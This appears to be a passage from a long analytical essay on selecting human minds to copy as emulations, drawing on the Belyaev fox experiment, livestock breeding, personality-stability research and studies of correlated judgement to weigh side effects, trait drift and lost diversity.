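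Other traits changed too. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. The tame foxes matured about a month earlier than other farm foxes and had, on average, one more pup per litter. A few vixens mated and had pups outside the normal season, but none of those pups survived to adulthood. After 12 generations, the resting level of stress hormones in the foxes' blood was slightly more than half that of a control group, and by 28 to 30 generations it had halved again.

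Tameness here means a mild temper and a liking for people, not a readiness to accept direction. Trut called the foxes that people raised as pets "as devoted as dogs but as independent as cats". The owner Caplan describes would want the devotion but not the independence.

### Did tameness cause the other changes?

Belyaev started with farmed foxes, not wild ones. Lord, Larson and colleagues traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s (*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, 2019). In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start the industry in Russia. The Canadian farmers had bred foxes for white markings, and photographs show foxes that were already friendly, including an adult with one floppy ear.

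Trut had written that the founders were farm foxes and tamer than wild ones, but their Canadian history weakens the claim that selecting for tameness produced the other changes. That claim is the main experimental support for the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that domestic animals are supposed to share. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the syndrome and found no trait that all ten included.

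They proposed three conditions for counting a trait as part of the syndrome. The trait must appear, or quickly become more common, when selection for tameness begins. It must be significantly more common in selected animals than in unselected ones. Within the selected group, tamer animals must be more likely to have it. No trait in the foxes met all three conditions. The published frequencies vary a good deal from trait to trait and came without tests of statistical significance.

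| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The foxes' ears, which feature in nearly every popular account, hardly differ. The difference in white patches is large, but Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain it. In a small breeding population, a gene can become common because a few founders happened to carry it. The curled tails may reflect mood, since foxes raise their tails when excited. Calmness may explain the longer breeding season, because chronic stress suppresses breeding in captivity.

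The archaeologist Melinda Zeder replied that finding signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot disprove its existence, as Gleeson and Wilson report in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023). Her reply is logically sound, but it does not support Belyaev's claim that his selection produced the traits. Dominic Wright and colleagues argued in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that the three conditions were too strict and that domestic animals do share a small core of changes, though they saw little evidence that the same genes cause them all. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that tameness, which domestic animals have by definition, is the only trait they clearly share.

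In *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), Rando, Alexander and colleagues, including Trut, confirmed the foxes' origins. They examined maternally inherited DNA from 369 farm foxes and traced every line to North America, mostly to eastern Canada. But one of the researchers told the University of Illinois that the Novosibirsk foxes were also among the most genetically diverse captive populations, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation for the white patches. The experiment remains strong evidence that hard selection can change temperament quickly, but weak evidence that tameness brings a fixed package of other traits with it.

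### One cause or several?

Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, proposed a single cause for the traits that domesticated mammals tend to share. Neural crest cells migrate through the early embryo and become pigment cells, parts of the face and the inner part of the adrenal glands, which help produce the body's response to danger. On this hypothesis, people who choose tame animals unknowingly choose ones that had fewer or slower neural crest cells as embryos. This would make the adrenal glands less active and the animal calmer. It would also keep some pigment cells from reaching the skin, leaving white patches, and change how the ears and jaws develop. Trut's group had already found that a gene for white markings in foxes delays the migration of pigment cells by about two days.

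Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, object that floppy ears and short faces are not universal among domestic animals, and that traits can change together without sharing a cause. Two unrelated genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, so selecting for one also spreads the other. In chickens, several domestication traits seemed to come from the same places in the genome until researchers bred more generations and found separate genes lying close together. They also think that signs of past selection on neural crest genes are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the same genes have many other functions in the body.

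Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Lord and colleagues report that white spots and tameness were not inherited together in rats bred for tameness. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that a dog's colouring did not predict its level of cortisol, a stress hormone. Gleeson and Wilson accept that the syndrome exists but attribute it to changes in breeding. For example, captive males no longer have to fight for mates, and females get more food but may be under more stress.

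The hypothesis still has defenders. *The domestication of the larynx* cites the fox experiment and a similar one with wild-caught rats, and a 2025 review, *WBSCR Locus*, attributes the syndrome to neural crest cells. Wilkins has said that it would count against the hypothesis if domestic animals had at least as many of these cells as their wild relatives. Counting the cells carefully would test the hypothesis more directly than compiling another list of genes.

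### Breeding for output

Most livestock breeders care more about milk, meat and eggs than about tameness. In 1998 Rauw and colleagues reviewed the effects of selecting for output and concluded that highly productive animals seem to be at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immune problems. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* explains this by how animals divide their energy. Breeders who choose only the fastest-growing chickens may be choosing birds that put more energy into growth and have less left for fighting disease. A meta-analysis it cites found that selection for fast growth in poultry had a large negative effect on immune function.

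van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, of livestock, add poor fertility, lameness and udder infections to the list. But the damage is not inevitable. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* cites dairy cows and rabbits that breeders selected for high output without such harm. Much seems to depend on what breeders leave out of their goals.

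Selection for output can also change temperament, though not always in the same direction. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production Efficiency, Coping Behaviour and Domestication* reports that hens with high feed efficiency were less aggressive than inefficient ones, but that selecting for more eggs produced more aggressive hens. Calm livestock gain weight faster than excitable livestock, yet selecting pigs for lean growth has favoured fearful, excitable animals.

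The pig results give a reason for caution about Hanson's method of projecting from today's productive people. Someone who knew only that calm animals grow faster would have expected calmer pigs. The results don't contradict each other, because weight gain and lean growth are different measures, but they suggest that the side effects of selection may depend on exactly which measure is used. For example, an employer who selects lawyers by how many contracts they draft may end up with a different kind of lawyer than one who selects by how many of those contracts hold up in court.

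### Where the comparison with copying breaks

Breeders can estimate a side effect in advance. Suppose they select on one trait and want to know how far a second trait will change in the next generation. The expected change, in standard deviations of the second trait, is

*i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r*

Here *i* is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are on the first trait. The heritability of a trait, *h*², is the share of its variation that comes from genes whose effects parents pass on, and the formula uses its square root for each trait. The genetic correlation, *r*, measures how closely the genetic influences on the two traits are linked, either because the same genes affect both or because the genes lie close together on a chromosome. If *r* is negative, the second trait falls as the first rises.

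For the selected trait, the formula reduces to *i* × *h*₁². The tamest 4.5 percent of males would average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20 percent of females about 1.4, so *i*, the average of the two, is about 1.75. Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to the experimenter. Tameness would then rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation if the foxes were ranked perfectly. A second trait with a heritability of 0.25 and a genetic correlation with tameness of 0.3 (both invented figures) would rise by about 0.16 standard deviations per generation, or 1.6 over ten generations if the rate held.

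Over the same ten generations, tameness would rise by about six standard deviations, so an average fox would be nearly as far from the original mean as the best of 10 billion people is from the human mean. Breeding can do this because every generation shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations, and the next round of selection starts from the best of those. Copying an adult creates no new combinations, so it can make an existing person common but cannot produce anyone more docile than the most docile person available, or create a new syndrome. Side effects like those of breeding could return if researchers altered copies by trial and error, as Shulman proposed, because one change to a brain may affect several traits.

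The formula also changes, because a copy gets the whole of a trait, whatever caused it. If a lawyer is patient because her first boss was strict, her copies will be patient too, though her children will not inherit that patience. Both heritabilities therefore drop out of the formula, and the ordinary correlation between the traits across people replaces the genetic one. The expected side effect is then *i* times that correlation, the calculation used earlier to check Hanson's list.

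But that is only an average, and a chooser copies a particular person. Suppose a tester ignores 20 traits that are unrelated to productivity and to one another. Breeding for productivity would leave the average of each trait roughly unchanged. The most productive lawyer, however, has nearly a four in ten chance of being at least two standard deviations worse than the mean on one or more of them. She might be unusually vengeful, for example, or easily bored. Only about one in 44 ordinary lawyers would have a given flaw that badly, but if she has it, all of her copies would start with it. Lord and colleagues' explanation for the white patches, chance among a few founders, is therefore a better guide to emulations than Belyaev's.

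An employer has one big advantage over a breeder, who may discover a side effect only after several generations. The employer can test an existing template for flaws before making a million copies of her. Screening would also reduce productivity only slightly. Rejecting everyone who is that far out on any of the 20 traits would remove about 37 percent of candidates. At Hanson's spread of productivity, the best remaining candidate would be expected to produce less than 2 percent below the best overall in a pool of 10 billion people, and about 3 percent below in a pool of 1,000 volunteers. The main difficulty is knowing which 20 traits to measure.

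### Hens that can live together

A worker's effect on her colleagues is easy to miss because it does not show up in her own output. Selecting workers for friendliness towards the boss does not guarantee that they will be friendly towards anyone else. When Trut's team tested tame fox pups in groups, the pups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's attention.

Poultry breeders have faced a deadlier form of this problem, because hens in crowded cages can peck each other to death. The geneticist William Muir put hens in cages of nine, all with the same father, and kept or rejected whole families according to how the group did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare and productivity in livestock* reports that deaths fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth. By then the hens were dying at about the same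 rate as unselected hens caged alone.

Muir's comparison was with hens living alone, so it does not by itself show that choosing the best individual layers would have failed. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime in growing rabbits* describes a more direct test of the two approaches in Japanese quail. Researchers selected one line for each bird's own growth and another for its growth together with its effect on its cage-mates. After 23 rounds of selection, the second line had become heavier. The first was no heavier and its death rate had risen, apparently because the birds that grew best did so in ways that harmed their neighbours.

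The same thing could happen in a law firm. Suppose one lawyer drafts ten contracts a day but lowers each colleague's output by half a contract, because she takes the simple cases and leaves the muddled files for others. Another drafts eight and raises each colleague's output by a quarter of a contract. In a mixed office, the first will look like the better worker. But in an office of nine copies of the first lawyer, the other eight would lower each copy's output by four contracts, to six, for a total of 54 a day. Nine copies of the second lawyer would draft ten each, for a total of 90.

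A chooser should therefore test teams as well as individuals. Testing each lawyer among her own copies would quickly expose the first one, who would have to work with eight people like herself. In a later quail experiment, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, weight rose about ten times as fast when birds lived with relatives as when they lived in random groups. But a lawyer who gets on well with her own copies may still be hard for others to work with. If her copies will work in mixed offices, the chooser should test them there too.

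Copying would make that trial unusually precise. The tester could save an office as it was one morning, run it twice with a different lawyer in one of the jobs, and compare how much the other eight people produced. Poultry breeders have to estimate the same effect from the records of many cages.

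## Whether a chosen mind's traits last in a new environment

Trials like these show how a lawyer works in the office where she is tested, but her copies may work for decades in places she has never seen, among thousands of other copies who share her childhood memories. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about how much a person's character carries over from one setting to another.

### One afternoon and one year

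In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel reviewed studies that observed the same people in different situations. If honesty is a trait, a child who cheats on a test should also be more likely than other children to steal. Mischel found that such links were weak. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, puts the correlations at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. The most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded that traits did not exist, and the dispute over whether they do became known as the person-situation debate.

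Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that averages over many acts are much easier to predict than single ones. A patient lawyer may snap at a client after sleeping badly, but the effects of bad nights average out over many days. In a follow-up, Epstein called single acts too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait, though he granted that behaviour often depends heavily on the situation.

Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, measured how much more consistent people's responses are when averaged over many occasions. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches that went off at two random times a day, and recorded how they felt each time. How productive a student felt at one moment had an estimated correlation of only 0.10 with how productive they felt at another. But students' averages over the first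 three weeks correlated at 0.65 with their averages over the next three.

Suppose lawyers' output varies as the students' feelings did, so that results on one afternoon correlate at *r* = 0.10 with results on another. If the ups and downs of different afternoons are independent, averages over two sets of *n* afternoons correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The last column of the table adds a hiring test that correlates at 0.5 with lawyers' long-run averages.

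| Afternoons averaged | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 250 (a working year) | 0.97 | 0.49 |

A lawyer whose long-run average is one standard deviation above a colleague's would do better than that colleague on only about 59 percent of afternoons, but would almost certainly do better over a whole year.

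Fleeson settles the debate by accepting both Mischel's point that traits predict behaviour poorly on a single occasion and Epstein's that they predict average behaviour over many occasions well. He asked people to rate their own behaviour several times a day, and found that a typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied from person to person. But people's weekly averages correlated at about 0.9 from one week to another, so he describes a trait as a distribution of behaviour with a stable centre.

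An employer could get this averaging in a single day by testing many copies at once, but this would not average out the starting mood, which all the copies share.

### New situations

A stable average in one kind of situation may not carry over to another. Diener and Larsen found that how productive students felt at work correlated at only 0.16 with how productive they felt at play, even after averaging about 28 occasions of each. With so few students, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.44. Negative feelings such as worry and anger carried over much better (0.74), while sociability showed almost no correlation (0.01). Some students were also more consistent than others across every change of situation, so someone choosing minds to copy might select for consistency too.

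Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that people also vary in stable patterns of the form "if A, then she does X". Their evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers recorded how often children became verbally aggressive in five situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult praised them. Child 9 was far more aggressive than other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than most when another child made a friendly approach. Child 9's patterns in two sets of observations correlated at 0.89, while another child's correlated at 0.49.

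A lawyer may be docile when her boss explains his reasons but stubborn when he shouts. An employer who has only seen her work for a considerate boss will overestimate her docility, just as people who met Milgram's volunteers outside his experiments might have thought them gentle.

Mischel and Shoda defined situations by their psychological features instead of by place, which makes it easier to predict behaviour somewhere new. A virtual office may be strange to the lawyer, but she has been criticised by bosses before, and her past reactions help predict how she would take criticism there. However, she has never been criticised by an exact copy of herself, or spent an afternoon knowing that somebody will delete her at six o'clock, so there is no record of how she responds to either situation.

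How she interprets such an event may matter as much as the event itself. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) had 189 people take part in standardised online group meetings. People's behaviour varied with how they saw the situation, even when it was much the same for everyone. Copies started from one saved state would probably interpret a new situation similarly at first, so if one takes deletion as a betrayal, most of the others may too.

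### Traits over decades

In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (2000), Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation between people's earlier and later scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. On these figures, the traits of someone scanned at 52 would be more likely to last than those of someone scanned at 20.

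Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues updated this work in *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), using newer studies of 178,503 people. They again found that stability rose through youth, but it increased little after 25. If so, an employer who waits until a candidate is thirty gets most of the available stability. They also found that people become more emotionally stable throughout life, which supports Hanson's expectation that old emulations would be calm.

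These correlations describe people who mostly stayed in one society and partly chose their own surroundings. A careful person tends to find a job that rewards care, which may help keep her careful. A copy has less choice if an employer assigns her to a job.

Jobs also change people. Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed employed American men in 1964 and again in 1974. They measured how complex each man's work was and how flexibly he thought, for example by asking him to weigh both sides of a practical question. After correcting for measurement error, they found that flexibility was very stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two interviews. Complex work still increased it, with an effect about a quarter as large as that of a man's earlier flexibility. They also found that men whose jobs left them little discretion became more inclined to conform to authority.

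The men in Kohn and Schooler's study were not assigned to jobs at random, and the more flexible thinkers tended to move into more complex work, so the researchers had to separate statistically the effect of the job on the man from the effect of the man on his choice of job. If they did so correctly, decades of routine contracts under close supervision might make a copied lawyer more docile but also a less flexible thinker. An owner who wanted only the docility would have to decide how much judgement he was willing to lose.

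### Star analysts who changed firms

The closest evidence on moving an able adult mind to a new environment comes from Wall Street. In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) followed 1,052 stock analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996, all of whom had appeared in an annual ranking based on the votes of professional investors. An analyst who changes banks usually stays in New York, covers the same industry and serves the same clients, so the main change is the firm. In interviews, 85 percent of the people asked thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm.

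Analysts who moved to new firms performed about 20 percent worse on average, and their performance had not recovered five years later. Groysberg and colleagues attribute this to what the analysts left behind, such as assistants, data systems and a sales team that promoted their work. New colleagues also resented them and sometimes withheld information.

Luck may explain part of the fall, because banks tend to hire analysts after unusually good years, and more ordinary years usually follow. But a decline caused by luck should appear wherever an analyst goes. In the later journal version, *Can They Take It With Them?*, analysts who moved to better-equipped firms, or who took their teams with them, showed no significant decline. Those who moved between equal firms did worse for only two years. Performance was measured by investors' votes, so the fall may also reflect investors noticing analysts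 less at a smaller bank.

A copied lawyer put to work elsewhere is like an analyst who changes firms, with the same brain in a new workplace. The copy would keep every skill and memory but could lose the same kinds of support as the analyst. With the spread of productivity Hanson uses, a 20 percent fall in output is about one standard deviation, which would put the best of 10 billion lawyers behind nearly 300 others who had not had to move.

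An employer could avoid much of this loss by copying the worker's assistants and files too, and Hanson already expects whole teams to be copied. Employers could also choose people who depend less on their firms. In IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?*, Groysberg reports that female stars often kept up their performance after moving. He thinks this was partly because they had relied less on networks inside the firm, which men often dominated, and partly because they chose new employers more carefully.

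### Cloned detection dogs

In 2007, South Korean scientists tried to reproduce an outstanding working dog by cloning a seven-year-old Labrador with an excellent record of finding drugs for the customs service. Seven puppies survived, and one later broke a leg. *Health and temperaments of cloned working dogs*, by Kim, Oh and colleagues, reports that the other six all passed the selection test after training, while only one of four naturally bred puppies from elite detection dogs did. *Behavioral analysis of cloned puppies derived from an elite drug-detection dog*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues (2014), gives pass rates of 86 percent for clones, counting the injured dog as a failure, and 30 percent for naturally bred dogs.

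The samples are very small. If clones and ordinary puppies were equally likely to pass, the clones would do at least this much better by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 9 percent if the injured dog counts as a failure. The six clones that passed also came from a single donor, so they are evidence about one choice of template.

The advantage seems to have lasted as the programme grew. Be Korea-savvy's *Clone Sniffer Dogs to Be Deployed in S. Korean Police* reports that about 80 percent of clones pass, compared with 30 percent of ordinary dogs, and that cloning saves 65 percent of the cost. Nearly all of that saving could come from training fewer dogs that fail, since raising the pass rate from 30 to 80 percent cuts the training cost per successful dog by about 63 percent. Guide and army dog programmes elsewhere pass roughly half their dogs, so cloning would help them less.

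A cloned dog inherits none of the donor's training. In notes for *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Gwern Branwen points out that clones are like identical twins born at different times, and tend to fall back towards the average. If genes account for half the variation in a trait, the clones of a donor three standard deviations above average should average only 1.5 above, while an exact copy would start at three. The dogs are therefore evidence that copying would work at least as well as cloning for filling the same job, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar environments, because the clones trained for the donor's occupation in the same country.

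### Thirty years later

A copy is identical to her template only at the start. Suppose an employer picks a lawyer three standard deviations above average in docility, and that people's docility, measured without error, correlates at 0.8 with their docility ten years later. The 0.8 is assumed, but it is roughly in line with the studies of personality over time. If copies changed as ordinary people do, after ten years they would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 32 in a million would be less docile than the average person. After thirty years they would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about 37,000 in a million would be less docile than the average person.

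The calculation probably overstates the drift, because it is based on stability continuing to fall at the same rate, while some differences between people seem to last for life. Copies in identical jobs would also live more similar lives than ordinary people do, which would keep their traits more alike but could change them all in the same direction. If a million copies slowly came to resent the same work, they would be harder to replace than a few thousand who drifted for separate reasons.

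Loyalties may change sooner than temperament. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* predicts that clones would be alike in intelligence and personality but often disagree about politics and religion, which depend less on genes. Copies of an adult would start with her convictions, but they could come to disagree too as their experiences diverged. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, and most emulations to identify more with their job and team than with their clan.

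Short-lived copies have no time to change, but the traits of the person they are copied from can drift over the years. In Hanson's example, a plumber who remembers 20 years of light work is copied a thousand times each morning, and every copy inherits any changes in him. If he has grown bitter, all of them start the day bitter. The clan could go back to an older saved state, but it would lose everything he had learned since.

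Age also limits how long any line can continue. Hanson thinks minds lose flexibility as they adapt to particular surroundings, and expects emulations to retire within a few subjective centuries because younger ones outcompete them. He suggests that emulations could learn what to expect by watching older copies in the same jobs. This would also help employers, but the first generation would have no older copies to watch.

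### Learning that one is a copy

Nobody has ever learned that she is a copy, so there is no direct evidence on whether a worker's devotion to her job would survive the discovery. It probably depends on why she works hard. A lawyer who enjoys untangling difficult clauses can enjoy it just as much in a virtual office. But if she worked hard to make partner or to give her children a better life, her copy may have neither the career nor the children, since the original still has both.

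High life satisfaction before the scan would not guarantee that the copy will be satisfied. Diener and Larsen found that students' satisfaction with life hardly depended on whether they were working or relaxing, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two. But the students were judging the same life in both situations, while the copy would be judging a different life from the one the person had before the scan.

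A volunteer would at least have expected to wake as a copy, but she would have agreed before she knew what it was like. A devoted worker may also take disappointment harder, as the zookeepers did when management failed the animals. If she believed the firm valued her in particular, learning that it has 4,000 copies of her could quickly end her loyalty.

### What trials could measure

A tester could measure the effect of the news directly by starting 200 copies from a state saved before the lawyer knew whether the scan had worked. Half would wake in a convincing simulation of her old office and believe they were the original, while the other half would learn that they were copies. Both groups would do the same contracts for 20 working days. If daily output varied by 30 percent of its average, and the days varied independently, the tester would very probably detect a 3 percent fall in output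 among those who knew.

Hanson expects emulations to agree in advance to spend time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. Under such an agreement, a tester could also map a lawyer's "if-then" pattern faster than the camp observers could map a child's. The tester would put fresh copies of the lawyer into the same meeting and change only the boss's manner, or whether the boss was one of the lawyer's copies.

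Slow changes in a copy's traits would cost more to detect. At a thousand times human speed, a copy lives thirty years in about eleven days. At $50 for each day she experiences, the hardware and power for those thirty years cost about $550,000. A hundred such copies would cost $55 million, minus whatever they earned from contracts. A large clan could easily afford that to protect a workforce of millions, but a small firm looking for a specialist could not.

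The trial would also need thirty years of believable surroundings, including colleagues, friends and rivals who would each cost as much to run as the lawyer herself. The tester could avoid this by putting her to work in the real economy and waiting. An economy full of emulations might change more in those eleven days than the tester could anticipate. Hanson expects output to double every few weeks, so the world the trial copies had adapted to might already be out of date.

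Copies tested separately also cannot influence one another. In real use, a lawyer with a grievance could describe it to a million copies who share her memories and are persuaded by the same arguments. A hundred isolated copies might each accept a pay cut that a million in contact would refuse. The tester could let the hundred talk to each other, but that would not show how they would act once they knew they supplied most of the country's lawyers.

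## What is lost when most workers come from a few minds

A million copies of one lawyer would tend to think of the same solutions and overlook the same risks. An economy that relied on copies of a few people might therefore have fewer ideas, and many firms might make the same mistake at once. Economists could in principle put a price on both losses. The world would also contain fewer kinds of people, which might be a loss even if every firm did better.

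### Fewer ideas

Hanson conceded that copies might do badly in creative trades, but he thought "standardized workers" would have an advantage in others, such as contract law, especially in building a reputation. A client who has used one copy knows roughly what to expect from the next, so good work by one copy brings business to the others.

Hanson expected copies to try hard to be different because of a claim about identical twins, but he gave no source for it, and twin research offers it little support. James Shields's 1962 study of British twins found that pairs raised apart were somewhat more alike in extraversion than pairs raised together, but it had only about 40 separated pairs. The Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which Thomas Bouchard and colleagues described in *Science* in 1990, found that twins raised apart were about as alike in personality, interests and social attitudes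 as twins raised together. Even if copies did want to stand out, they might change their clothes and hobbies long before they changed how they do their work, such as how they read a contract.

A simple computer model shows why a group of similar experts can do worse than a randomly chosen group. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, had small programs search a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, for the highest value. Each program had three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. When it got stuck, the next program took over from there, and the search ended when the whole group was stuck. Over 50 trials, the ten best programs reached an average value of 92.6, while ten random ones reached 94.5. The best programs used similar steps, so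 they got stuck in the same places.

A single clan is more uniform than a group of the ten best programs. In one typical run, the best program scored 87.3 alone, the ten best scored 93.2 as a group, and ten random ones scored 94.7. An extra copy of a program adds nothing in this model, so ten copies of the best would also have scored 87.3. Most of the gain came from using several different programs, and a little came from trading ability for variety. If real research worked like this, a firm should avoid staffing its laboratory from one clan, but it could still hire from the ten best.

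Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain their result. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions guarantee that any one problem solver sometimes fails and that all of them together always succeed. She added that an employer could apply it only by making large numbers of clones of every applicant. Emulation would make that possible, but the theorem assumes that many copies do no better than one. Thompson pointed out that ten people painting a house would probably divide it up, rather than paint the same wall ten times as ten copies of an algorithm would.

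Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, imagines making 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a very hard problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, 99 of them would be useless. But real copies could split up the cases, check one another's proofs and follow different hunches. They would still be stuck if the solution needed an idea that none of them was likely to have.

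Thompson thought the random groups had won because randomness often improves a search, and that variety contributed little. Grim, Singer and colleagues tested this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) by choosing groups that covered as many step lengths as possible. These groups beat the random ones, which supports Hong and Page's explanation.

But Grim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the problem. In the original model, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so the best program on one ring has mostly been lucky and may do badly on the next. When values changed more smoothly from point to point, skill carried over between rings, and groups of the best programs usually won unless the programs had a much wider range of steps to draw on. Contract law is probably closer to the smooth case, because next month's contracts will resemble this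 month's, while some basic research may be closer to the random one. These comparisons are only tentative, since *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when varied groups outperform groups of the most able.

In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, Gwern Branwen expects "clan secrets", discoveries that a clan of clones keeps to itself, to be a serious obstacle to science. A clan could run very precise experiments on itself because its members vary so little. Branwen estimates that it could run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of the same quality as an organisation testing the same number of ordinary people. But a treatment that cures one clan might not work on another, and the clan that found it would have little reason to pay for a trial that might help its rivals. Emulated clans could run even more precise experiments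 and would have the same reason to keep the results secret.

### Shared errors

Firms often ask several people to judge the same thing so that their errors partly cancel out. Suppose *n* judges make errors with the same variance *σ*², and any two judges' errors correlate at *ρ*. The error of their average then has a variance of *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). The average of *m* independent judges has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth, a comparison that Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, applied to experts:

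*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*ρ*. If copies' errors correlate at 0.5, the average of a million copies' estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent judges' estimates. If one lawyer's estimate of a company's value is typically off by $10 million, the average of a million copies' estimates will typically be off by about $7 million.

The closest real example to consulting many copies of one mind is asking one person to judge the same thing repeatedly. van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed nearly 1.2 million guesses from contests at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated how many small objects were in a large container. Two guesses by the same person correlated at more than 0.8 when made at the same time and at about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. Averaging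 even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 people.

Newly made copies may be like one person guessing twice in a row, in which case averaging a million of their answers would be little better than asking one of them. Copies that have spent years in different jobs should do better. But expertise may make copies more redundant. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within*, trained people to estimate the number of stars on a screen. The trainees' answers became so consistent that averaging several from the same person no longer helped. Training also made the answers more accurate, so a clan of experts would share smaller errors than a clan of beginners.

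Using more clans helps less if they make the same mistakes. A thousand independent clans, each worth two independent judges, would be worth 2,000. But if employers choose every clan for the same traits, the clans may share some blind spots. If the errors of workers from different clans correlate at 0.1, the variance of the overall average across *K* very large clans is *σ*²(0.1 + 0.4/*K*), so a thousand clans are worth only about ten independent judges.

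| Clans consulted | Worth if clans are independent | Worth if clans correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 200 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 |

In the last column, the first ten clans provide most of the benefit. Adding clans cannot raise the limit above 10 judges while the correlation between clans is 0.1, but halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise it to 20. An employer who wants better judgement should therefore look for clans that make different mistakes.

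Ordinary people share errors too, so it would be unfair to compare clans with perfectly independent judges. In the 2015 casino contest, the typical guess was 86 percent too high, and collecting more than 400,000 guesses did not correct the error. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite studies in which experts' opinions correlated at 0.60 to 0.97. Experts agree partly because they are right, but also because they tend to have similar training and look at the same data. An employer could make copies' errors less alike by giving the copies different teachers and evidence. AI judges already show a clan-like pattern. In *SynthAVE* (2026), their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families.

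Shared errors also matter when nobody is averaging the workers' judgments. Suppose a firm has 1,000 lawyers drafting contracts, and each has a 1 percent chance of misreading a new law. If they err independently, about ten will get it wrong, and the firm can repair their contracts. If they are copies who all read the law the same way, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 get it wrong. The expected number of bad contracts is the same in both cases, but the firm may not survive if every lawyer makes the mistake.

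American farmers suffered a loss of this kind in 1970. Seed companies had widely adopted a breeding line that made no fertile pollen, which saved them from paying workers to remove the tassels from seed plants. About 85 percent of the country's corn carried the gene responsible, which also made the plants especially sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The epidemic destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop, worth roughly $1 billion.

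Farmers had planted many different hybrids, so counting varieties would have made the crop seem more diverse than it was. Counting clans could mislead in the same way. If employers chose a thousand clans for their calm about deletion, all of them might share some weakness that goes with that calm.

Seed companies still had the older lines and soon went back to them. An emulation economy could also keep scans of people whom nobody currently wants to copy. Storing a scan costs far less than running a worker, but a stored mind cannot notice a mistake or suggest an idea until someone runs it. Unlike corn, the first copy to discover that she has misread a law can warn the others. Such warnings would help when mistakes come to light gradually, but not when all the damage happens within hours.

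### When a market would pay for variety

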